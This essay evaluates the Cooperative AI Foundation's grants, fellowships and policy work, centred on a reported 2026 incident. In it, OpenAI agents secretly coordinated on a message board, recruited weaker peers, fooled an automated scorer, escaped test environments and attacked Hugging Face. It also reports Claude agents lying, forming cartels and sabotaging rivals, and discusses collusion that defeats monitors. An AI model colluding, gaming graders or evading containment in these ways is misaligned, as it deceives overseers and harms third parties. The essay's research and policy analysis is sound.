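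The last hazard has some experimental support. In a simulated business contest, Claude agents lied, threatened rivals, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic traced this to training on business tasks and training to resist hostile agents. When it omitted that training from a later model, the behaviour disappeared. In another Anthropic experiment, agents given slightly different instructions for the same codebase tried to shut each other down, and some resorted to sabotage.

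OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from *multi-agent training*, in which it taught models to share a task with other agents. Agents without tools for working together found other ways to do so, and this became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the internal model. OpenAI's explanation may be right, but this increase alone doesn't prove it. Agents that shared information may have scored better, and training would then have rewarded the sharing directly.

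Anderson would be less worried if team training explained the behavior, because developers could change it. If agents instead discover for themselves that secret cooperation benefits them, the same thing could happen under many kinds of training. One test would be to train two versions of a model, one of them without any teamwork, and compare how often each contacts other agents against instructions. Only a few companies could afford to do this with a leading model, but researchers could try it on smaller ones.

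Anderson doubts that adding another AI monitor would solve the problem. As long as secret cooperation earns a higher score, training will favour agents that hide it better. He concludes that researchers are far from knowing how to balance these aims.

### "None of this was unanticipated"

Anderson writes that "None of this was unanticipated", and the foundation's 2025 report supports this claim well. Hammond and colleagues warned that groups of agents could combine or collude to develop dangerous abilities or goals that no single agent had. They described swarm attacks and agents that pool their abilities to get past individual safeguards, and they complained that developers tested models only in isolation. In their experiment with the AI grader, they even anticipated the target of OpenAI's agents, which spent much of their effort on fooling an automated scorer.

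Other parts of the report fit the OpenAI agents less well. Hammond and colleagues called emergent agency speculative and knew of no example among advanced AI agents. They also gave a lot of attention to messages hidden inside innocent-looking text, but the agents at OpenAI wrote mostly in readable English, on a board that one of the company's teams had seen.

A list of three failures and seven risk factors is also so broad that almost any trouble among agents would fit it. A sharper forecast would have included roughly when such an attack would happen, its size or the kind of training that would lead to it. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the attack an "absolutely wild incident" and a major warning shot. So someone who works on AI risk for a living could know that such attacks were possible and still not expect this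 one.

Foresight also did little to prevent the attack. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which summarises OpenAI's technical report, the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. People saw the message board in use in late May, about six weeks before the attack. If they couldn't get the company to act in time, a general warning in a technical report was unlikely to do so.

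Hammond and colleagues recommended tests of whether agents can defeat safeguards together, ways to monitor networks of agents, and identifiers that show which agent did what. Running such a test on the internal model might have revealed the problem earlier. But in 2025 these recommendations were mostly directions for research, and no finished test was available to OpenAI.

After the attack, OpenAI announced more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access, stricter alignment requirements and much more monitoring of its models' reasoning. Most of these are containment measures that a security engineer would have recommended without any theory of cooperation. They do less to stop agents from taking on each other's goals, one of the four causes OpenAI lists for the incident. Companies can't isolate agents in the same way when they deploy them to work with other firms' agents.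 Those agents will need to distinguish a peer's reasonable requests from its attempts to recruit them, and research on cooperation has more to offer on that problem.

### One developer's agents

The Hugging Face attack is an awkward example for the foundation because every agent involved worked for OpenAI, so there were no rival principals and nothing to bargain over. The foundation's 2025 rules had favoured work on agents with different objectives and generally excluded alignment projects. A critic could say that the most important multi-agent incident so far was an alignment failure repeated 700 times, and that the foundation had been funding work on a different problem.

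One answer is that the 2025 report covers this case. Hammond and colleagues count it as collusion when agents with compatible interests work together against their developer's wishes, and they warned that collusion could defeat safety schemes in which one AI system checks another. Anderson's fourth lesson offers another answer. If teaching agents to cooperate can lead to collusion, people who study cooperation should study collusion too.

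The agents' interests weren't identical either. Each had its own task to pass, and research on how to fool the scorer was a public good among them. Any agent could use the results, but some agent had to sacrifice its own run to do the experiments. In the public goods game, a selfish agent leaves that to others. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others that had little computing budget left, or that believed they had already spoiled their chances, and pressed them to make the sacrifice. An agent that thinks it has a 2% chance of passing gives up almost nothing by helping, so even a weak inclination to help its peers is enough, while an agent with an 80% chance would need a much stronger one. The foundation's grantees have studied similar problems for years, though usually in the hope of increasing cooperation.

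The agents also got in each other's way. OpenAI quotes one complaining that others had ignored its requests to pause and were blocking its work. The agents invented signals such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared equipment, with partial success. This miscoordination was lucky for OpenAI and Hugging Face, because agents better at sharing equipment and settling disputes would probably have done more damage. Vanessa Kosoy has raised the same worry, that misaligned systems are more dangerous when they coordinate well. The attack therefore strengthens the case for studying how agents cooperate but weakens the case for making them better at it in general.

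### The $10 million fund

The joint fund predates the attack. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced it on 11 June, with up to $10 million for researchers worldwide. The other partners are the foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, also supports the fund. OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack on 21 July, leaving applicants 18 days to take account of it before the 8 August deadline.

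The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* sets out two sizes of grant, up to $300,000 and from $300,000 to $1 million, each for one to two years. The $10 million would pay for ten of the largest grants, or 33 at the top of the smaller tier. It is more than two and a half times the total value of the 17 grants the foundation had listed by July 2025. Companies can take part in a project but can't lead one.

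Besides agent protocols and monitoring, Google DeepMind's four priorities cover realistic test environments and the science of how networks of agents behave. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, three earlier papers inspired the call:

- *Distributional AGI Safety*, from Google DeepMind, considers the possibility that highly capable AI will arise from networks of specialised systems, each of them limited, instead of from one powerful model.
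- *Scaling Trust*, from ARIA, proposes infrastructure that would let agents make secure contracts with each other without a middleman.
- *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* is the foundation's own report.

If a network of today's specialised agents could do what people expect of a much stronger single model, the systems the foundation worries about may arrive sooner than forecasts for single models suggest.

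The call is about agents deployed by different actors, so the Hugging Face attack is not central to it. An applicant who wanted to study why one company's agents banded together would have to explain how the results apply to mixed populations. That should be fairly easy for a monitoring method but harder for a study of OpenAI's training. The funders also ask whether commercial interests would solve the problem anyway, and OpenAI has strong reasons to stop its agents breaking into other companies.

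Most of the questions in the call are old. How agents can keep promises, recognise each other and build a reputation would have been familiar to Dafoe and colleagues in 2020, and the funders trace their own ideas back to work from the 1980s. But the systems have changed, and a project on commitment can now study, in a simulated market, agents that firms might deploy.

Results from the test environments and monitoring methods could be in use before the end of the decade. The science of agent networks could take much longer, since Google DeepMind says researchers still lack the tools to predict when a group of agents will suddenly gain new abilities. The call therefore sets an earlier target date for all four priorities, but it shortens the wait for useful results for only some of them.

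The funders planned to tell applicants their decisions in autumn 2026. The call allows both tools for today's agents and general theory, so how the funders divide the money between them will be better evidence of their time horizon than the call's wording.

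## Whether the research can be used in time

Research on cooperation can be correct and still come too late to be used. If the big online marketplaces have already settled how AI purchasing agents make promises to each other, a better method may change very little. Anyone who expects advanced AI soon therefore has a reason to doubt the value of research that takes years to become useful.

### The objection from short timelines

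We can write a grant's expected value as a product:

expected value = value of the result if used × chance that the research succeeds × chance that the decisions it could inform are still open when it is ready

The objection concerns the last term. Suppose the decisions have the same chance of closing every year and never reopen. The median time until they close is four years if that chance is about 16%, and 24 years if it is about 2.8%. The table shows how much of its value a project keeps in each case.

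| Result ready after | Median of 4 years | Median of 24 years |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2 years | 71% | 94% |
| 6 years | 35% | 84% |
| 10 years | 18% | 75% |
| 20 years | 3% | 56% |

If a two-year project and a six-year project cost the same and are equally likely to succeed, the slower one's result must be worth about twice as much to justify choosing it under the four-year median, but only 1.12 times as much under the 24-year median. A 20-year project, the longest in the foundation's range, would need a result worth about 23 times as much as the two-year project's under the four-year median, and about 1.7 times as much under the 24-year median.

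The payoff horizon is the time until the research can be used, which may be longer than the grant. A two-year grant for research on binding promises belongs in the six-year row if engineers then need four more years to build something a marketplace can use.

The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because people sometimes revisit decisions. OpenAI changed how it isolates and monitors its agents after the attack on Hugging Face, and a shock like that gives older research another chance to be used. Some decisions also haven't come up yet. For example, a regulator can't choose a test for cartels among agents until it has decided to require one.

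### What the forecasts measure

The two medians resemble two current forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo 2026) gives the April forecasts of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for an "automated coder". An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's was mid-2030, a little under four years from October 2026.

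The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a much later date, 2050, for a different event, the arrival of artificial general intelligence. That is the median expert forecast, assuming it arrives before 2100. The institute defines artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

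Lifland's date and the institute's are 20 years apart, but they are for different events, so the gap isn't simply a disagreement. A company could stop needing human programmers long before any system outperforms very good lawyers, accountants and architects. Neither event would by itself make it too late for research to influence a decision. A company with an automated coder could still change how its agents bargain, while a marketplace might settle on a poor protocol next year with the agents it already has.

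Forecasts can also change faster than a grant portfolio. In three months, Kokotajlo and Lifland each moved their median forecast earlier by about a year and a half, which is roughly the length of one of the foundation's grants. They did so partly because they had raised their estimate of how quickly AI systems were gaining the ability to complete longer tasks. A funder that rebuilt its programme after every such update would complete few projects.

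### Replies in favour of slower grants

A funder can give weight to both medians, for example 70% to the four-year case and 30% to the 24-year case. A six-year project then keeps 50% of its value on average, and half of that comes from the less likely 24-year case. A two-year project keeps 78%, so the six-year project has to be worth 1.56 times as much to match it, compared with twice as much in the four-year case alone.

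A funder may also have more influence if AI arrives later, because money is hard to spend well quickly. A new laboratory takes time to hire, and the foundation couldn't find enough suitable projects for even half of its 2024 grant budget. With more time, the same money can train researchers who go on to train others, and institutions have longer to adopt their findings. If every result were worth twice as much when AI arrives later, the required multiple in the example would fall from 1.56 to 1.41.

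Some of this influence would disappear as others entered the field. With 20 more years, governments and companies would probably fund much of the research themselves, and the foundation's contacts at Google DeepMind and Microsoft would matter less if other companies overtook those two. The reply seems strongest for training and for research that others will keep neglecting.

Another reply is that a slow project can deliver some of its value early. Say a six-year project produces a third of its value after two years, a third after four and the rest after six. On the four-year median, it keeps 52% of its value, compared with 35% if everything came at the end. The first third might be a clear definition, a reusable test or a student who knows how to run one. Other researchers could build on the concept of safe Pareto improvements, for example, before anyone had a version fit for real disputes.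 The foundation could get some of this benefit by asking applicants what would be usable if the project had to stop halfway.

### If AI systems do the research

AI systems might finish a research agenda that people began. Suppose people spend two years on a six-year project, and then AI systems that work eight times as fast take over. They finish the remaining four years of work in six months, so the project is ready after two and a half years. On the four-year median, it keeps 65% of its value, compared with 35% if people do all the work.

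The same assumption can make the human work nearly redundant. Without those two years of human work, the AI researchers would have needed nine months for the whole project. The result would have been ready only three months later and kept 62% of its value.

This is a serious argument against paying people today to prove theorems that a machine may prove cheaply in 2029. It is weaker if AIs that can do good research arrive late, or if they are much better at some parts of the work than others. The automated coder is a milestone in software engineering, and it is much easier to check whether a program runs than whether a theory of fair bargaining is right. At the foundation's 2026 summer school, Caspar Oesterheld proposed better datasets and benchmarks to improve how language models reason about such questions, according to the foundation's *‘Cooperative AI Summer School 2026’ Event Recap*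 (2026). Such work would make later research by AIs more useful instead of competing with it.

Faster researchers also can't do much to speed up tasks that depend on other people. They can't make rival companies agree quickly on a protocol, or shorten a three-year study of how negotiators use advice.

The strongest case for acting first is that AI researchers may themselves collude. A company that automates its research will have many agents working together on one system, roughly as OpenAI did in July 2026 when its agents began recruiting each other. People need to know how to detect collusion in such a group before they rely on its findings, especially its findings about collusion. One of the foundation's 2026 PhD fellows plans to build a simulated research environment with several agents, some of them decoys that test whether the others will collude. If automated research is near, this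 project becomes more urgent and much of the pure theory less so.

### What the impact report measures

The Cooperative AI Foundation has published little evidence on whether any of this research informs decisions in time. In its 2024 accounts, it wrote that its first impact report would begin to track outcomes against expectations "from year to year". Tilli introduced that report in March 2025 as a record of the foundation's activities since its inception and its reasons for expecting them to have an impact. The foundation's list of blog posts showed no second impact report by September 2026, so the yearly comparison had not yet appeared there.

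Most of the published measures are counts and surveys, which show how many people came to an event and what they thought of it soon afterwards. To estimate counterfactual impact, the foundation would also need to know what those people would have done without the event.

The foundation counted 46 participants at its 2024 summer school, and 74% reported that it had increased their motivation to pursue a career in cooperative AI, which is 34 people if everyone answered. But most were students who had just started a PhD in a related subject or hoped to start one soon, so many may have been heading for the field already. Motivation in the week of an event is also a weak predictor of someone's career. Most survey respondents from that year's retreat for 38 senior researchers said it had led to new projects or collaborations. This is closer to a real outcome, though some of them would have met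 at a conference anyway.

### Fellowships and summer schools

A student who starts a PhD in 2026 will probably finish around 2030 or later, by which time half the value of the research will be gone on the four-year median. But PhD students publish before they finish. Emanuel Tewolde, who joined the first group of fellows in January 2025, co-authored the 2026 comparison of contracts and reputation among language models.

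The table draws on the accounts and on announcements that include the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Summer School 2025* (2025).

| Programme | Applicants | Participants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Summer school, 2024 | – | 46 |
| PhD fellowship, first cohort | 150 or 177 | 16 |
| Summer school, 2025 | – | over 65 |
| PhD fellowship, second cohort | 240 | 14 |
| Research fellowship in Cape Town, 2026 | about 1,000 | 10 |
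| Summer school, 2026 | – | 45 |

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2025) gives 177 applications for the first PhD fellowship, while the accounts give 150. The higher figure explains the reported 35% rise the next year. Interest grew by either count, but this doesn't show that the foundation caused the growth, because agents became much more prominent over the same period.

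Eight of the first 16 fellows already had ties to the foundation. Six had supervisors who had received its grants, including Vincent Conitzer and Sergey Levine, one worked for the foundation as a research engineer, and one had been a visiting scholar at FOCAL. The money may have helped them do better work or stay in the field, but it probably didn't introduce them to it. The second group seems to include more newcomers, since only three of its 14 members had supervisors who had received the foundation's grants.

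According to the Cooperative AI Foundation, fellows in the 2026 group get annual budgets for expenses such as computing and conferences. A smaller group of "scholars" also receives up to $40,000 a year towards living costs, for up to three years. The foundation calls this money a top-up, which suggests that most recipients would be doing a PhD anyway. It therefore probably affects what they study and how well they can study it, not whether they become researchers.

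The figures in the table add up to nearly 200 people, but the programmes overlap. Six of the people who won prizes or honourable mentions at the 2026 summer school had already been chosen for one of the fellowships. The total therefore overstates how many people the programmes reached, but the overlap is mildly encouraging because a field grows partly by keeping the people it trains.

The Cape Town fellowship offers better evidence than most, because a three-month programme fed into research published within the same year. AI Safety South Africa ran the programme, with mentors from Google DeepMind, MIT and other institutions. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* (2026), it accepted around one applicant in 100, and Akash Kundu used it to work on cooperation between similar agents, the subject of the experiments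 he published with FOCAL researchers that year.

Manifund's fundraising page *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* records that the foundation pledged $100,000 on condition that the organisers raise another $35,000, although they expected the foundation to waive the condition. The programme was therefore still looking for money when the foundation made its pledge, so that support may well have made a difference. Two other funds also eventually contributed, and they might have covered part of the gap.

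In a smaller partnership, the foundation paid $34,147 for two researchers to attend MATS under Max Kleiman-Weiner's supervision. Tilli and Eddington reported in July 2025 that both researchers were continuing their projects in an extension of the programme and hoped to publish. One of them, Zora Che, was also among the first PhD fellows.

The foundation could learn much more from people it turned down. It judged that roughly 29 of the applicants it rejected for the first PhD fellowship had sent in relevant, high-quality applications, and it could find out how many of them now work on cooperation between AI systems. If nearly all of them do, the fellowship probably changed few careers. If hardly any do, it may have changed many, though the successful applicants were presumably more committed from the start. Only a large difference would mean much with groups this small, but the check would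 take little more than a few days of searching and some emails.

### The European Code of Practice

The foundation's clearest claim to policy influence is its work on the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they meet some of their duties under the EU's AI Act. The foundation joined the consultation in 2024, presented a short version of its draft report on multi-agent risks and gained a place in the working groups on risk taxonomy and risk mitigation. It reported in its accounts that later drafts had adopted most of the additions it proposed to bring multi-agent risks into the taxonomy.

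The final text, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), came out in July 2025. A month later, in *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions*, two of the foundation's staff, Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz (2025), called it the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of interactions between agents. By their account, the subject survived into the final version. But the accounts and the article both come from the foundation, and neither shows how much of the foundation's wording survived, because the accounts don't list its additions and the article doesn't mention its part in the drafting.

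Publishing the original proposals beside the final clauses would answer that, but it wouldn't show whether other participants would have raised multi-agent risks anyway. Some influence is plausible, particularly on how the Code describes those risks, because the foundation had an unusually detailed draft report to offer at the right moment.

The European Commission says the safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. This is an advantage for the foundation, because a sentence that affects only those companies can matter a great deal if their models run most of the world's purchasing agents.

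The Code also gives the timelines objection a specific deadline. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz expected a European standards committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, to produce standards that would replace the Code by 2027. A two-year project that starts at the end of 2026 would finish too late for the first version of those standards. If the committee keeps to that date, it will have to rely on research that already exists or is nearly complete. Later revisions might use research finished after that, but by then companies will have built their procedures around the first version.

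### The 2026 governance memo

In September 2026 the foundation published a memo on governing systems of many agents, based on a workshop with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026) lists five areas for action:

- Identify: give agents standard IDs, and keep registries of models.
- Evaluate: test how agents behave with other systems, including whether they collude.
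- Monitor: watch deployed agents continuously, with automatic ways to contain them.
- Report: record incidents before they grow into wider failures.
- Incentivise: use liability, insurance and purchasing rules to reward responsible behaviour.

In the purchasing example, an ID would let the supplier find out whose agent was hoarding, and liability would give that firm a reason to care. Both measures suit a short timeline because they depend on governments and companies agreeing on who keeps the register and who pays, rather than on a new theory of cooperation. Evaluation and monitoring depend more on unfinished research.

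A year earlier, Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz had already proposed agent IDs, registries and central incident reporting, by analogy with the tracking systems that broadcast a ship's position and ownership. Hammond and colleagues had recommended identifiers and monitoring before that. The foundation's policy advice has been consistent, and the difficulty is getting someone to act on it.

The memo is too recent to judge by its results. The workshop brought together 40 experts, according to *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), the Cooperative AI Foundation's page for a follow-up seminar on 10 September. The seminar's listed speakers include Sebastian Hallensleben, who is affiliated with the European standards committee. Inviting him makes sense if the committee is about to write rules, but holding a seminar does not in itself influence those rules.

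Governments are also commissioning research. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared by the Gradient Institute for the Australian government, offers a framework for deploying agents across organisational boundaries, a subject very close to the foundation's. Officials evidently want this kind of analysis. But if they can get it from other organisations, a funder adds more by paying for the tests and methods that general accounts of the risks call for than by paying for the accounts themselves.

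### Use by AI companies

There is little published evidence that AI companies use the research. Companies usually release a model with a *system card*, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Anderson wrote in August 2026 that these cards contained almost no tests of several agents together. The two exceptions he named were some basic capability tests in the card for Anthropic's Opus 5 and Vending Bench Arena, the simulated business contest in which Claude agents formed cartels. He didn't link either to the foundation's grants. If his account is complete, no system card includes a result from GovSim or the Concordia contest, the two best-known sets of language-model tests connected with the foundation.

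Monitoring is no more advanced. To Anderson's knowledge, every current method tracks one agent's actions at a time. He cites work by Makins and colleagues showing that this fails when someone splits a harmful task among several agents.

Companies may run tests that they don't publish, and an engineer can use an idea without citing it. The gap in the system cards is still striking, because a company would normally publicize such a test there, and because Anderson was writing more than a year after the EU's Code had acknowledged the risk.

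Lack of time doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. After Claude misbehaved in Vending Bench Arena, Anthropic changed the training for Opus 4.8. A test can affect how a company builds its next model if the test is easy to run on new models and identifies something developers can change. Developers can't learn what to fix from a score for how long five agents preserve a lake. Researchers could make such tests more useful by reporting which instructions, training data or contract rules change the result.

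For now, the foundation's links with companies are mostly personal. Google DeepMind researchers have taught at its summer school and mentored its fellows in Cape Town. Oesterheld, who helped lead FOCAL, is now listed under Redwood Research, one of the two organisations behind the outside investigation of OpenAI's agents. These links could bring research into use faster than journal papers do, but they leave little evidence. Google DeepMind, which is paying for the joint fund, could make them easier to assess by reporting which of the resulting tests it runs on its own models.
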